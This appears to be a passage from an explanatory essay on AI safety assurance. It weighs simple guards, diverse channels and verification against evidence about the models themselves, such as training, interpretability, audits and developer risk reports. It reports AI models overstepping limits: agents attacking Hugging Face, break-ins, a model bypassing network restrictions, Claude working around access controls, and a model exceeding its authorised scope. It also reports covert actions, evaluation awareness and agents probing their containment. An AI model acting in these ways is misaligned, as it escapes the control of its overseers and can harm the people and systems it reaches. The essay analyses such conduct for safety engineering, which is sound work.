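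*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a general version of this design called Simplex. Designers define a safe region and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which a simple controller can always keep the system safe. The simple controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of the recovery region. For the drone, the safe region is the whole quarry, and the recovery region excludes states in which the drone could no longer stop in time. In a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

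The guard ensures only that the drone stays inside the quarry. The drone could still hit a crane there, so the safety case must also show that a crash inside the boundary would be tolerable, perhaps because nobody works there during flights.

### Eight ways to arrange the parts

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI system into a perception part, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action part, which uses that model to decide what to do. They consider two kinds of guard. An action guard checks planned actions against a model built by learned perception. A backup guard uses conventional software and simple sensing of its own, like the drone's. They compare eight arrangements.

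| | Arrangement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and action, no guard | Unassured | Everything depends on opaque parts |
| 2 | As 1, with a backup guard | Assured | The guard needs no learned part |
| 3 | As 1, with an action guard using the same model of the surroundings | Unassured | If perception misses an object, so does the guard |
| 4 | As 1, with both guards | Assured | The backup provides the assurance, and the action guard reduces how often it must act |
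| 5 | As 3, but the guard has its own learned perception and model | Unassured | Neither model is assured |
| 6 | Two different perception systems build one model, which the action part and its guard share | Weakly assured | Diversity gives some confidence in the model |
| 7 | As 6, with a backup guard | Assured | The backup has to act less often than in 4 |
| 8 | As 7, with several backup guards and a detector that selects one for the current conditions | Assured | The detector must be assured too |

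"Assured" covers only the properties that the backup guard checks. Bloomfield and Rushby favour arrangements 4, 7 and 8, in ascending order of preference. They add that readers with some confidence in well-examined learned components may read "unassured" as "somewhat assured".

The ratings of arrangements 5 and 6 are debatable. In arrangement 5, the guard can stop the car for a pedestrian the main system missed. In arrangement 6, the two perception systems must agree on a single picture, and a mistake in combining their results affects both the action part and its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arrangement 6 because separate models that nobody compares give no assurance. Yet for language models, they recommend an external guard based on arrangement 5 and mark it "weakly assured".

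### What a simple guard adds

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much a simple guard can add to the reliability of a complex system. Their system has two channels and stays safe if either acts correctly. The first channel is complex and fails with probability p_A per demand. The second is simple enough that it may be fault-free, and p_B is the probability that it is not.

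The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if the second is fault-free. If it does have a fault, the worst case is that it fails on every demand on which the first channel fails. The system's failure probability is therefore at most

p_A × p_B

For the drone, suppose the network would leave the quarry on one flight in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard is fault-free. The limit is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per flight. To support that figure by testing the whole system, engineers would need three million flights without a failure, compared with 30,000 to support 10⁻⁴ for the network.

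Engineers cannot multiply two failure probabilities in this way, because a demand that is hard for one channel may also be hard for the other. But the guard either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the next demand. A gust of wind that makes the network fail does not change the probability that a programmer made a mistake in the guard last year. The calculation already assumes that a faulty guard fails whenever the network does.

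The 10⁻⁶ is an average over the engineers' uncertainty. In 99 cases out of 100, a guard like this one never lets the drone out, and in the remaining case the drone may escape on one flight in 10,000.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The guard must be fault-free for every demand it will meet. A wrong map of the quarry counts as a fault, and a broken satellite receiver needs a calculation of its own.
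- The first channel's chance of failure must not depend on whether the guard has a fault. A neural network that just flies badly meets this condition. A capable agent that probes the guard and misbehaves only after finding a weakness does not, because it fails more often when the guard is faulty.
- The engineers' doubts about the two channels must be separate. If there is a chance of one in 10,000 that a shared mistake has made both useless, this alone adds up to 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the calculated limit.
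- The limit covers only failures to intervene. Needless interventions require a separate limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a pure form of the dependability view that gives the learned component no credit. This means setting p_A to 1 in the formula, which leaves a limit of only 10⁻². To get down to 10⁻⁶, engineers need evidence about how often the learned component fails, which they can get from tests alone.

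### When the guard has to recognise things

A car's guard cannot store a map of where pedestrians will be. It has to recognise them, which usually takes machine learning. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had sensed her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept changing its mind about what she was. Bloomfield and Rushby give the sequence from the official investigation. (Lidar measures distance with laser light.)

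| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified her as crossing. At about 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 108 metres in those 5.6 seconds, and it could have stopped in about 26 metres of hard braking. An action guard that used the same model of the surroundings would have predicted her path no better. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Uber's way of combining sensors particularly poor. They say that better methods have replaced it, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

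The accident is also evidence for simple guards. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The human operator was supposed to be the last guard, but she had been looking at her phone.

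### Components that fail together

A manufacturer could give the guard its own learned perception system, built by a different team from different data. If each system missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million.

The classic reason for doubting such figures is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same awkward parts of the geometry.

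Language models make shared errors too. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). Without reference material, the models averaged 73.5% correct. On the worst question, 33 of the 34 chose a wrong answer that a radiologist had marked as high-risk, meaning that acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

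An error in the answer key could explain a result like this on a single question, but groups of models shared errors on many others. Wind and colleagues combined models in four groups of three and took a majority vote in each. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions. If the models failed independently, each at the panel's average error rate of 26.5%, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong answer even less often.

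One group combined models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. All three chose the same wrong answer to 7% of the questions. When they received the same retrieved reference pages, the group's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87%, but the share of questions on which all three made the same error also rose, to 9%. The increase in shared errors amounts to only four questions, so it may be chance, but it is also consistent with shared information leading the models to the same mistakes.

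Guards may do better than these groups because their task can be easier than the main system's. For example, a guard may only need to detect something solid in the road, without deciding whether it is a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this kind of diversity, but they warn that a simpler model is not assured just because it seems more trustworthy. They call the result weakly assured because nobody can yet say how much diversity helps in a particular case.

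### Guards that intervene too often

A manufacturer could instead keep the guard simple and accept that it will sometimes stop the car for no reason. Jackson and colleagues say a guard should be verifiable (small enough for engineers to check completely), tolerant (it does not intervene needlessly) and sensitive (it catches real dangers in a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional guard for a self-driving car is unlikely to have all three properties.

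In their example, a lidar guard has to work in snow. If it stops the car whenever 10% of the laser points show something close, snowflakes may stop the car on an empty road, and a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view still goes unnoticed. If the threshold is 90%, the guard will miss more real obstacles. A program that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would do better but would probably be too complex to verify.

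Needless braking can also kill. If a guard brakes hard without cause once every 1,000 miles, and one in a million of these stops leads to a fatal rear-end crash, the guard itself causes one death per billion miles. That is as many deaths as the tenfold target for driverless cars allows in total.

Emergency braking also covers few kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing systems did nothing to prevent collisions with crossing traffic at intersections. But they note that a guard may not need to recognise every cause of an accident, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve.

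### Narrower conditions and more layers

One reply to these objections is to restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for example, does not need to recognise cyclists. Such a restriction works at the planning stage, but it gives up part of what made the learned system attractive.

The restriction can apply to the guard alone. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes guards for very narrow domains, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. A car would carry several of these guards and a detector to choose between them, as in arrangement 8. This reduces false alarms, because the guard for city traffic is off on the highway. But the car's safety then depends on the detector, which probably needs machine learning itself. Bloomfield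 and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough for adequate assurance, but someone would still have to demonstrate this for roadworks, slip roads and flooded streets.

Another reply is to add layers. Nuclear plants have an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits while it runs, and an assured shutdown system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version for cars, the main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A backup guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety system between the two would detect an unidentified object earlier and change lanes as a precaution.

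The middle layer needs only weak assurance because its role is to reduce how often the backup has to brake, and the backup still provides the protection. Suppose the backup would brake once every 1,000 miles without the middle layer. If the middle layer prevents 99% of these stops, the backup brakes once every 100,000 miles. If it prevents only 90%, the backup brakes ten times as often but still protects passengers against the hazards it covers. The extra stops carry some risk, so the manufacturer still has to measure how well the middle layer works.

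### Outputs that a simple program can check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Working out a timetable for a railway network is hard, but a short program can check that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at once. The check works the same way whether an engineer or an opaque model produced the timetable. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to plans, designs and program code, where conventional tools can verify the result. However, a tool may be unable to judge very original work, such as an airplane with different left and right sides. Engineers must also tell the tool what to check, and they may get that wrong.

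Jackson and colleagues extended the idea to perception. In their design, the main system chooses lidar points that show a clear path ahead and passes them to the guard as a certificate. The sensor signs each point electronically, so the main system can select points but cannot invent them. The guard checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance and that the points are close enough together that an obstacle of a certain size could not fit between them. The main system can leave out points from snowflakes, but if it also leaves out those from a fallen branch, the guard rejects the certificate because of the resulting gap.

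They tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The guard took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part that filtered the snow and prepared the certificate. They verified the guard's code by hand and used an automated tool to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

The guarantee depends on working sensors and brakes, and a tall but very thin object can fit between the points. The guard cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. If the road is clear but the main system fails to produce a good certificate, the guard stops the car anyway. The experiment shows that a guard can use the results of complex perception without trusting them, but it used a model car in confetti, so it gives little evidence of how often a real car would stop needlessly.

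### When there is no fixed specification

General-purpose language models pose a different problem because it may be unclear what a guard should check. Bloomfield and Rushby say that people recognise a correct answer from such systems when they see it but cannot easily specify one. For example, the same rewrite of an essay would be helpful if the user is improving their English but harmful if the user is a student hiding plagiarism.

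The dependability view's main response is to guard the application instead of the model. A medical assistant doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons, so its developer can block the whole subject. If the assistant transcribes consultations, a conventional program can compare every drug in the transcript with the patient's prescriptions and flag any that do not match. This check would catch an invented drug, a known type of error in speech transcription, but not a missing sentence about an allergy. The developer can claim strong assurance only for the property the program checks.

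An agent that acts through software tools is sometimes easier to guard than one that only talks. A payment system can refuse any transfer above £100 whatever the agent says, much as the drone's guard enforces a boundary. But this limit stops only large transfers, and a fraudulent £20 payment may look just like a legitimate one.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways such agents might fail, and propose checks at three points. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and the rules, before the agent has observed its surroundings. The second checks whether current conditions fall within the agent's operational design domain, and limits which tools the agent may use and how many steps it may take before a human review. The third monitors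 the agent's actions as they happen.

In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. The first check rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest hours. The second blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit for a dimly lit corridor. The third monitors the robot's movements.

Each layer checks something the others cannot, so the layers do not multiply safety as the two channels do. If each layer's guarantee holds for 99.9% of tasks, all three hold together for at least 99.7%, since in the worst case the three failure probabilities add up. Bensalem and colleagues say they have only sketched the architecture. They have yet to work out how to estimate the probabilities from dependent observations, keep them valid as conditions change, and handle several agents at once. The first layer also has to translate an informal request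 into something a program can check, which brings back the problem of the missing specification.

### Judgements from 2024 and 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby also distrust language models because, as they wrote in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, presented in October 2024, these systems have "no world model at all and are therefore completely unpredictable". In June 2025 they still called language models "model-free" but allowed that implicit models of the world may emerge in training. In the same report they wrote that true artificial general intelligence was "not yet in sight" but conceded that it could be developed in the near term. In October 2025 they called the threats from it remote.

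Later evidence makes these judgements look too confident. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, though it does not claim that the model is a general intelligence. It is hard to see how a system could do this without some working model of each environment.

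However, an engineer cannot learn from the score whether the system's model of a hospital ward is accurate, or how to inspect that model. The main argument for guards depends only on learned components being opaque, so it holds even if language models have rich models of the world.

Bloomfield and Rushby also argued in June 2025 that artificial general intelligence would be no great threat by itself until machines could form teams with shared goals, an ability the two considered unique to humans. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated in a way their operators had not intended, though people may disagree about whether the agents shared a goal in the human sense.

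The environment that failed to contain those agents was not an assured guard, so the incident does not refute the dependability view. But it shows that agents may look for weaknesses in whatever contains them. For such agents, engineers cannot assume that the first channel's failures are unrelated to faults in the guard, and the limit of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² depends on that assumption.

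## The trustworthiness view and its evidence

A guard can keep a drone inside a quarry because a few instruments provide all the information the guard needs. A model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a treatment is much harder to guard. A guard that could check whether the treatment suits the patient would need almost as much medical knowledge as the model, and its makers would probably have to train it the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that where AI provides most of a system's function, checking that function will probably involve more AI.

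Supporters of the trustworthiness view start from this difficulty. If the checker is as opaque as the system it checks, people still need grounds for confidence in a learned component, though they do not need to understand it completely. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a justified probability that the failure rate is below some value. Knowing how developers trained a model, what happens inside it and what auditors found could help justify that probability, much as reading the code does for a brake computer.

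Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum from systems in which AI only perceives the surroundings to systems in which it does everything. They favour the "safe use of AI" but say that, as the share of AI grows, engineers tend to move to "safe AI", where the model itself has to behave well. They think attempts at safe AI typically provide little credible assurance. Whether they are right depends on whether the evidence can establish a failure rate, a comparison between models, or only that nobody has found a problem.

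### Requirements and training data

Engineers who cannot read a learned component's logic can still examine its training data. The best-known procedure is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Each stage of AMLAS adds evidence to the safety case. Engineers start from the safety requirements of the whole system and work out what the learned component must do to meet them. They then set requirements for the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and check it again inside the finished system.

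For a pedestrian detector, the data requirements might call for enough pictures of people at dusk, in wheelchairs and pushing bicycles. A reviewer can count these pictures without understanding the model's weights. Meeting the requirements removes known causes of failure, but only those that someone thought to list, and the count does not measure how often the finished detector will miss a person.

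Dong, Huang and colleagues proposed a way to obtain that number in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023). They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each so small that every input in it should get the same answer. They estimate how often real demands fall in each cell and how often the model fails there, and calculate the failure probability with the formula p = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + …

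The result is a real failure rate only if the examined cells cover nearly all the demands. If they miss 0.1% of demands, the upper limit on the failure rate is no better than about one in 1,000, because the model might fail on all of those. This problem is severe for pictures. Even for grey pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, classing each pixel as light or dark gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰. Dong and colleagues therefore work with a compressed description of each picture, and an assessor then needs evidence that the compression keeps the details that matter.

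### Proofs about neural networks

Neural network verification checks every input in a region at once, without sampling. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the car brakes whenever the result exceeds 0.4, it will brake for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

A verifier can repeat this calculation layer by layer, but the ranges it computes soon become wider than the true ones. Suppose a and b each lie between 0 and 1, one step computes a + b, another computes a − b, and a later step adds the two results. The total is 2a, which lies between 0 and 2. A verifier that treats the two results as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 3. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything. Better methods track how the results are related but need far more computation.

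In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used such a method on networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that for inputs within set ranges a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. For that property, the proof is stronger evidence than any failure rate obtained by testing.

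It was possible because distance and speed are numbers that a formula can refer to. No formula describes which camera pictures contain a pedestrian, so for image networks, researchers usually prove that small changes to a particular picture would not change the network's answer. This helps against slight interference, but it gives little assurance about pictures of pedestrians that are not close to any the researchers checked. For a language model, a property such as "never gives dangerous medical advice" is harder still to write as a formula.

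### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

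Britain's research agency ARIA funds a related programme called Safeguarded AI. The proposal lies between the two views, because the AI can remain opaque while a conventional program checks the proof. The proof would give the kind of numerical limit that assurance needs, but the limit holds only within the world model. If ε is the proved limit, δ is the share of real demands on which the world model is wrong, and γ is the share that result in harm the specification does not forbid, then the probability of harm is at most ε + δ + γ. With ε at 10⁻¹² and δ at 10⁻⁵, the guarantee for the real world is no better than about 10⁻⁵.

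Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps engineers follow to build critical systems. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse hazards, set safety requirements, validate that these address the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify the implementation and assemble the assurance case. Guaranteed Safe AI covers the environment, the safety requirements and verification. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the other steps may be implicit, but they consider hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the assurance case the most difficult and the most likely to fail. Hazard analysis and validation keep γ small in the formula above.

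The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a hazard that an assessment missed. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its models contributing to chemical or biological weapons as very low, without considering the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. After discovering that the filters on those platforms had been off, the company raised the February rating to low. It wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. A proof about the filters themselves would not have revealed that they were off.

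### Training on written principles

Developers of language models mostly rely on training rather than proof. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of answers by the same principles and use the comparisons as the reward in a further round of training. OpenAI uses a related method, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

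In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether such training reduces covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model was about 30 times less likely to act covertly in those tests, but this does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tests to provoke covert actions. They also found that models acted covertly less often when aware of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

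Bloomfield and Rushby argue that training will always leave harmful answers, because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. This resembles Koopman's example of 100,000 faults, where repairing the ones already seen hardly helps. However, training may remove many related defects at once, including unseen ones, as the result on unfamiliar tests suggests. Developers still cannot count the remaining defects.

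### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is research into what the numbers inside a model represent. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell apart the model's internal activity in different cases, such as honest and dishonest answers. Researchers can also change this activity and observe what the model does, which gives stronger evidence that the activity affects behaviour.

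This evidence can help answer questions that ordinary tests cannot. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and the model's misbehaviour increased in some cases. Testers could therefore estimate how much the model's good results depended on its recognising the test, at least where they had found the right signals.

Complete explanations are much harder to obtain. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers said their method for tracing how a model computes an answer gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A probe also detects only what its training examples represent. If a probe for dishonesty finds nothing, the model may be honest, or its dishonesty may look different from the examples.

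Developers can use an imperfect probe as an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing being monitored. Evidence from inside the model helps to operate a guard in this case, so it does not have to justify confidence in the model by itself.

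### Audits

An audit combines these methods to look for bad behaviour that the developer has not specified in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find it.

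The experiment shows that access matters and that audits can work. But three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated all ten target failures. If those ten were independent trials, they would support a success rate of at least 74% at the same confidence level. Neither result estimates how many untargeted failures remain.

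A search of past behaviour can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts found three break-ins by the company's models. The search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

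Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the larger collection includes many transcripts of other kinds of work. Neither rate is the chance of a break-in when an agent has internet access. The second search found all four known incidents, but by the same calculation as for the audits, this only supports a detection rate of at least about 47%. Even this figure may be too high, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it set up the search.

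### How Anthropic reaches a rating

Anthropic combines such evidence in published assessments of the risk that its models will act harmfully on their own. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* starts with "prior expectations" based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. These expectations are an attempt to supply the prior confidence that tests alone do not provide.

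Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives the reasoning in detail for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, they could not have hidden them reliably over so much use, and warning signs would have appeared. None did, so Anthropic concludes that its way of building models probably does not produce such goals. It gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than previous releases. Even without that doubt, the formula for a method that has always succeeded would give a probability of only 11/12 that the next model will be good after ten good ones.

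The training evidence is just as hard to turn into a number. Anthropic reviews its training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards) to find any that might reward misbehaviour. The review found and corrected numerous problems but missed some, and Anthropic has not quantified how well it works. If there are 100 faulty environments and the review has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches them all is about three in 100,000. With a detection rate of 99% the chance rises to 37%, and with 99.9% it rises to 90%. The prior therefore depends heavily on the detection rate.

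Some causes of misalignment would not appear in that review. Anthropic expects to see signs in the training data if training rewards bad behaviour directly, or rewards a minor fault that develops into a worse one. It does not expect such signs if the behaviour was left over from the first stage of training, if individually harmless examples teach something harmful in combination, or if the model deliberately produces harmless-looking data.

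The assessment then combines the chance that a model attempts something harmful with the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attempt and monitoring normally stops 99% of attempts. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance that monitoring misses it gives a risk of one in 10,000. But if the models most likely to make an attempt are also the best at avoiding detection, monitoring may stop only half of their attempts, which would raise the risk to one in 200.

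One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims: such misalignment is "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on deliberate attempts to produce it, "somewhat unlikely" based on the training process, and "unlikely" based on tests of the finished models.

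Whether four weaker claims can support the stronger one depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, each starting from even odds. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to (1/9)² × (3/7)², which gives a probability of about 0.2%. If they all depend on the same fact, together they support a probability no lower than 10%. They partly depend on whether the model can hide its goals well, since that ability would weaken the evidence from both the tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists stronger hidden abilities and unnoticed evaluation awareness among the assessment's limitations.

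Anthropic's risk ratings have risen over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 the rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it rose to "low", which Anthropic attributed to the break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also rates the misalignment risk as low.

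These ratings only rank the risk. They show that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, and the August change shows that evidence can move the rating in an unwelcome direction. But to decide whether the risk is tolerable, a regulator would need a numerical limit like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, especially because the harm is so severe. Anthropic's example is an increase of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

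Outside reviewers have had varying access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on other materials as well as an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

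Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further unintended behaviour, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects, but an assurance case would still have to count them as departures from required behaviour.

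### OpenAI's safety cases and a model it held back

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

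The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines, which combine the dependability and trustworthiness views. To improve the model, developers should clean the training data, penalise cheating, track how often the model recognises tests and set limits at which training stops. To contain it, they should isolate it, monitor it live and keep records that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use. They describe good practice, but a safety case also needs a top claim, such as a limit on escapes per training run, and an argument that the practices are enough to support it.

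One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that would alert a monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns OpenAI's discovery that graders had accidentally seen this reasoning while some recent models were being trained. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. The mistake still shows why an assurance case needs both the training rules and evidence that the team followed them.

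OpenAI has also withheld a model because of its test results. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

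Tests support a decision to reject a model much better than a decision to release it. Suppose a standard allows one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks. A model exactly at that limit would have about a one in 6,500 chance of taking three or more unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks, so a developer who sees three can confidently reject the model. If the model takes none in 1,000 tasks, the developer can claim only that the rate is below about one in 330.

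OpenAI writes in the same document that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it therefore depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps frontier models off the live internet. In September, a model in training bypassed the network restrictions through a configuration error. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

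OpenAI says that a model's alignment and the controls around it become more important as the model moves into wider use. The company therefore relies more on the model's own behaviour when the model has more access and can do more harm. This is hard to avoid, because a fully isolated model can do little useful work, but it means that the evidence for alignment has to be strongest at release.

### The European aviation approach

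The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on AI trustworthiness since 2020. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and models that do not keep learning in service. EASA supplements conventional development assurance with "learning assurance". To provide this, an applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, controls the training and verifies that the model performs well on data it has not seen.

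EASA also expects that applicants may not always be able to explain a learned component well enough, so it includes risk mitigation, such as monitoring the component or providing a backup. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness for consultation. Unlike most language model developers, an aircraft manufacturer starts with a defined function and an established target for failures, so it can tell how much evidence is missing and what the rest of the system must provide.

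### Whether red teaming matches the risk

Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that the corporate and national safety frameworks they had examined considered only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The frameworks' usual remedy was to adjust the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. In 2025 they added that a threat to human existence would require massive assurance even if its probability were low, yet regulators gave much of their attention to "trivial tests".

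A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If ten thousand attacks fail, the result limits the system's estimated failure rate only against attackers who choose their methods as the red team did. By the rule of three, that rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300. Someone who claims that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million therefore needs to rely almost entirely on other evidence.

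Defenders can reply that skilled attackers look for the worst case, so their failure is stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary requests. This is reasonable, though nobody knows how much stronger. They can also say that the complaint is out of date, because OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated training systems, which tests the isolation as well as the model. But defenders who say this accept much of the criticism, since OpenAI adopted stricter isolation because it could not depend on the model alone.

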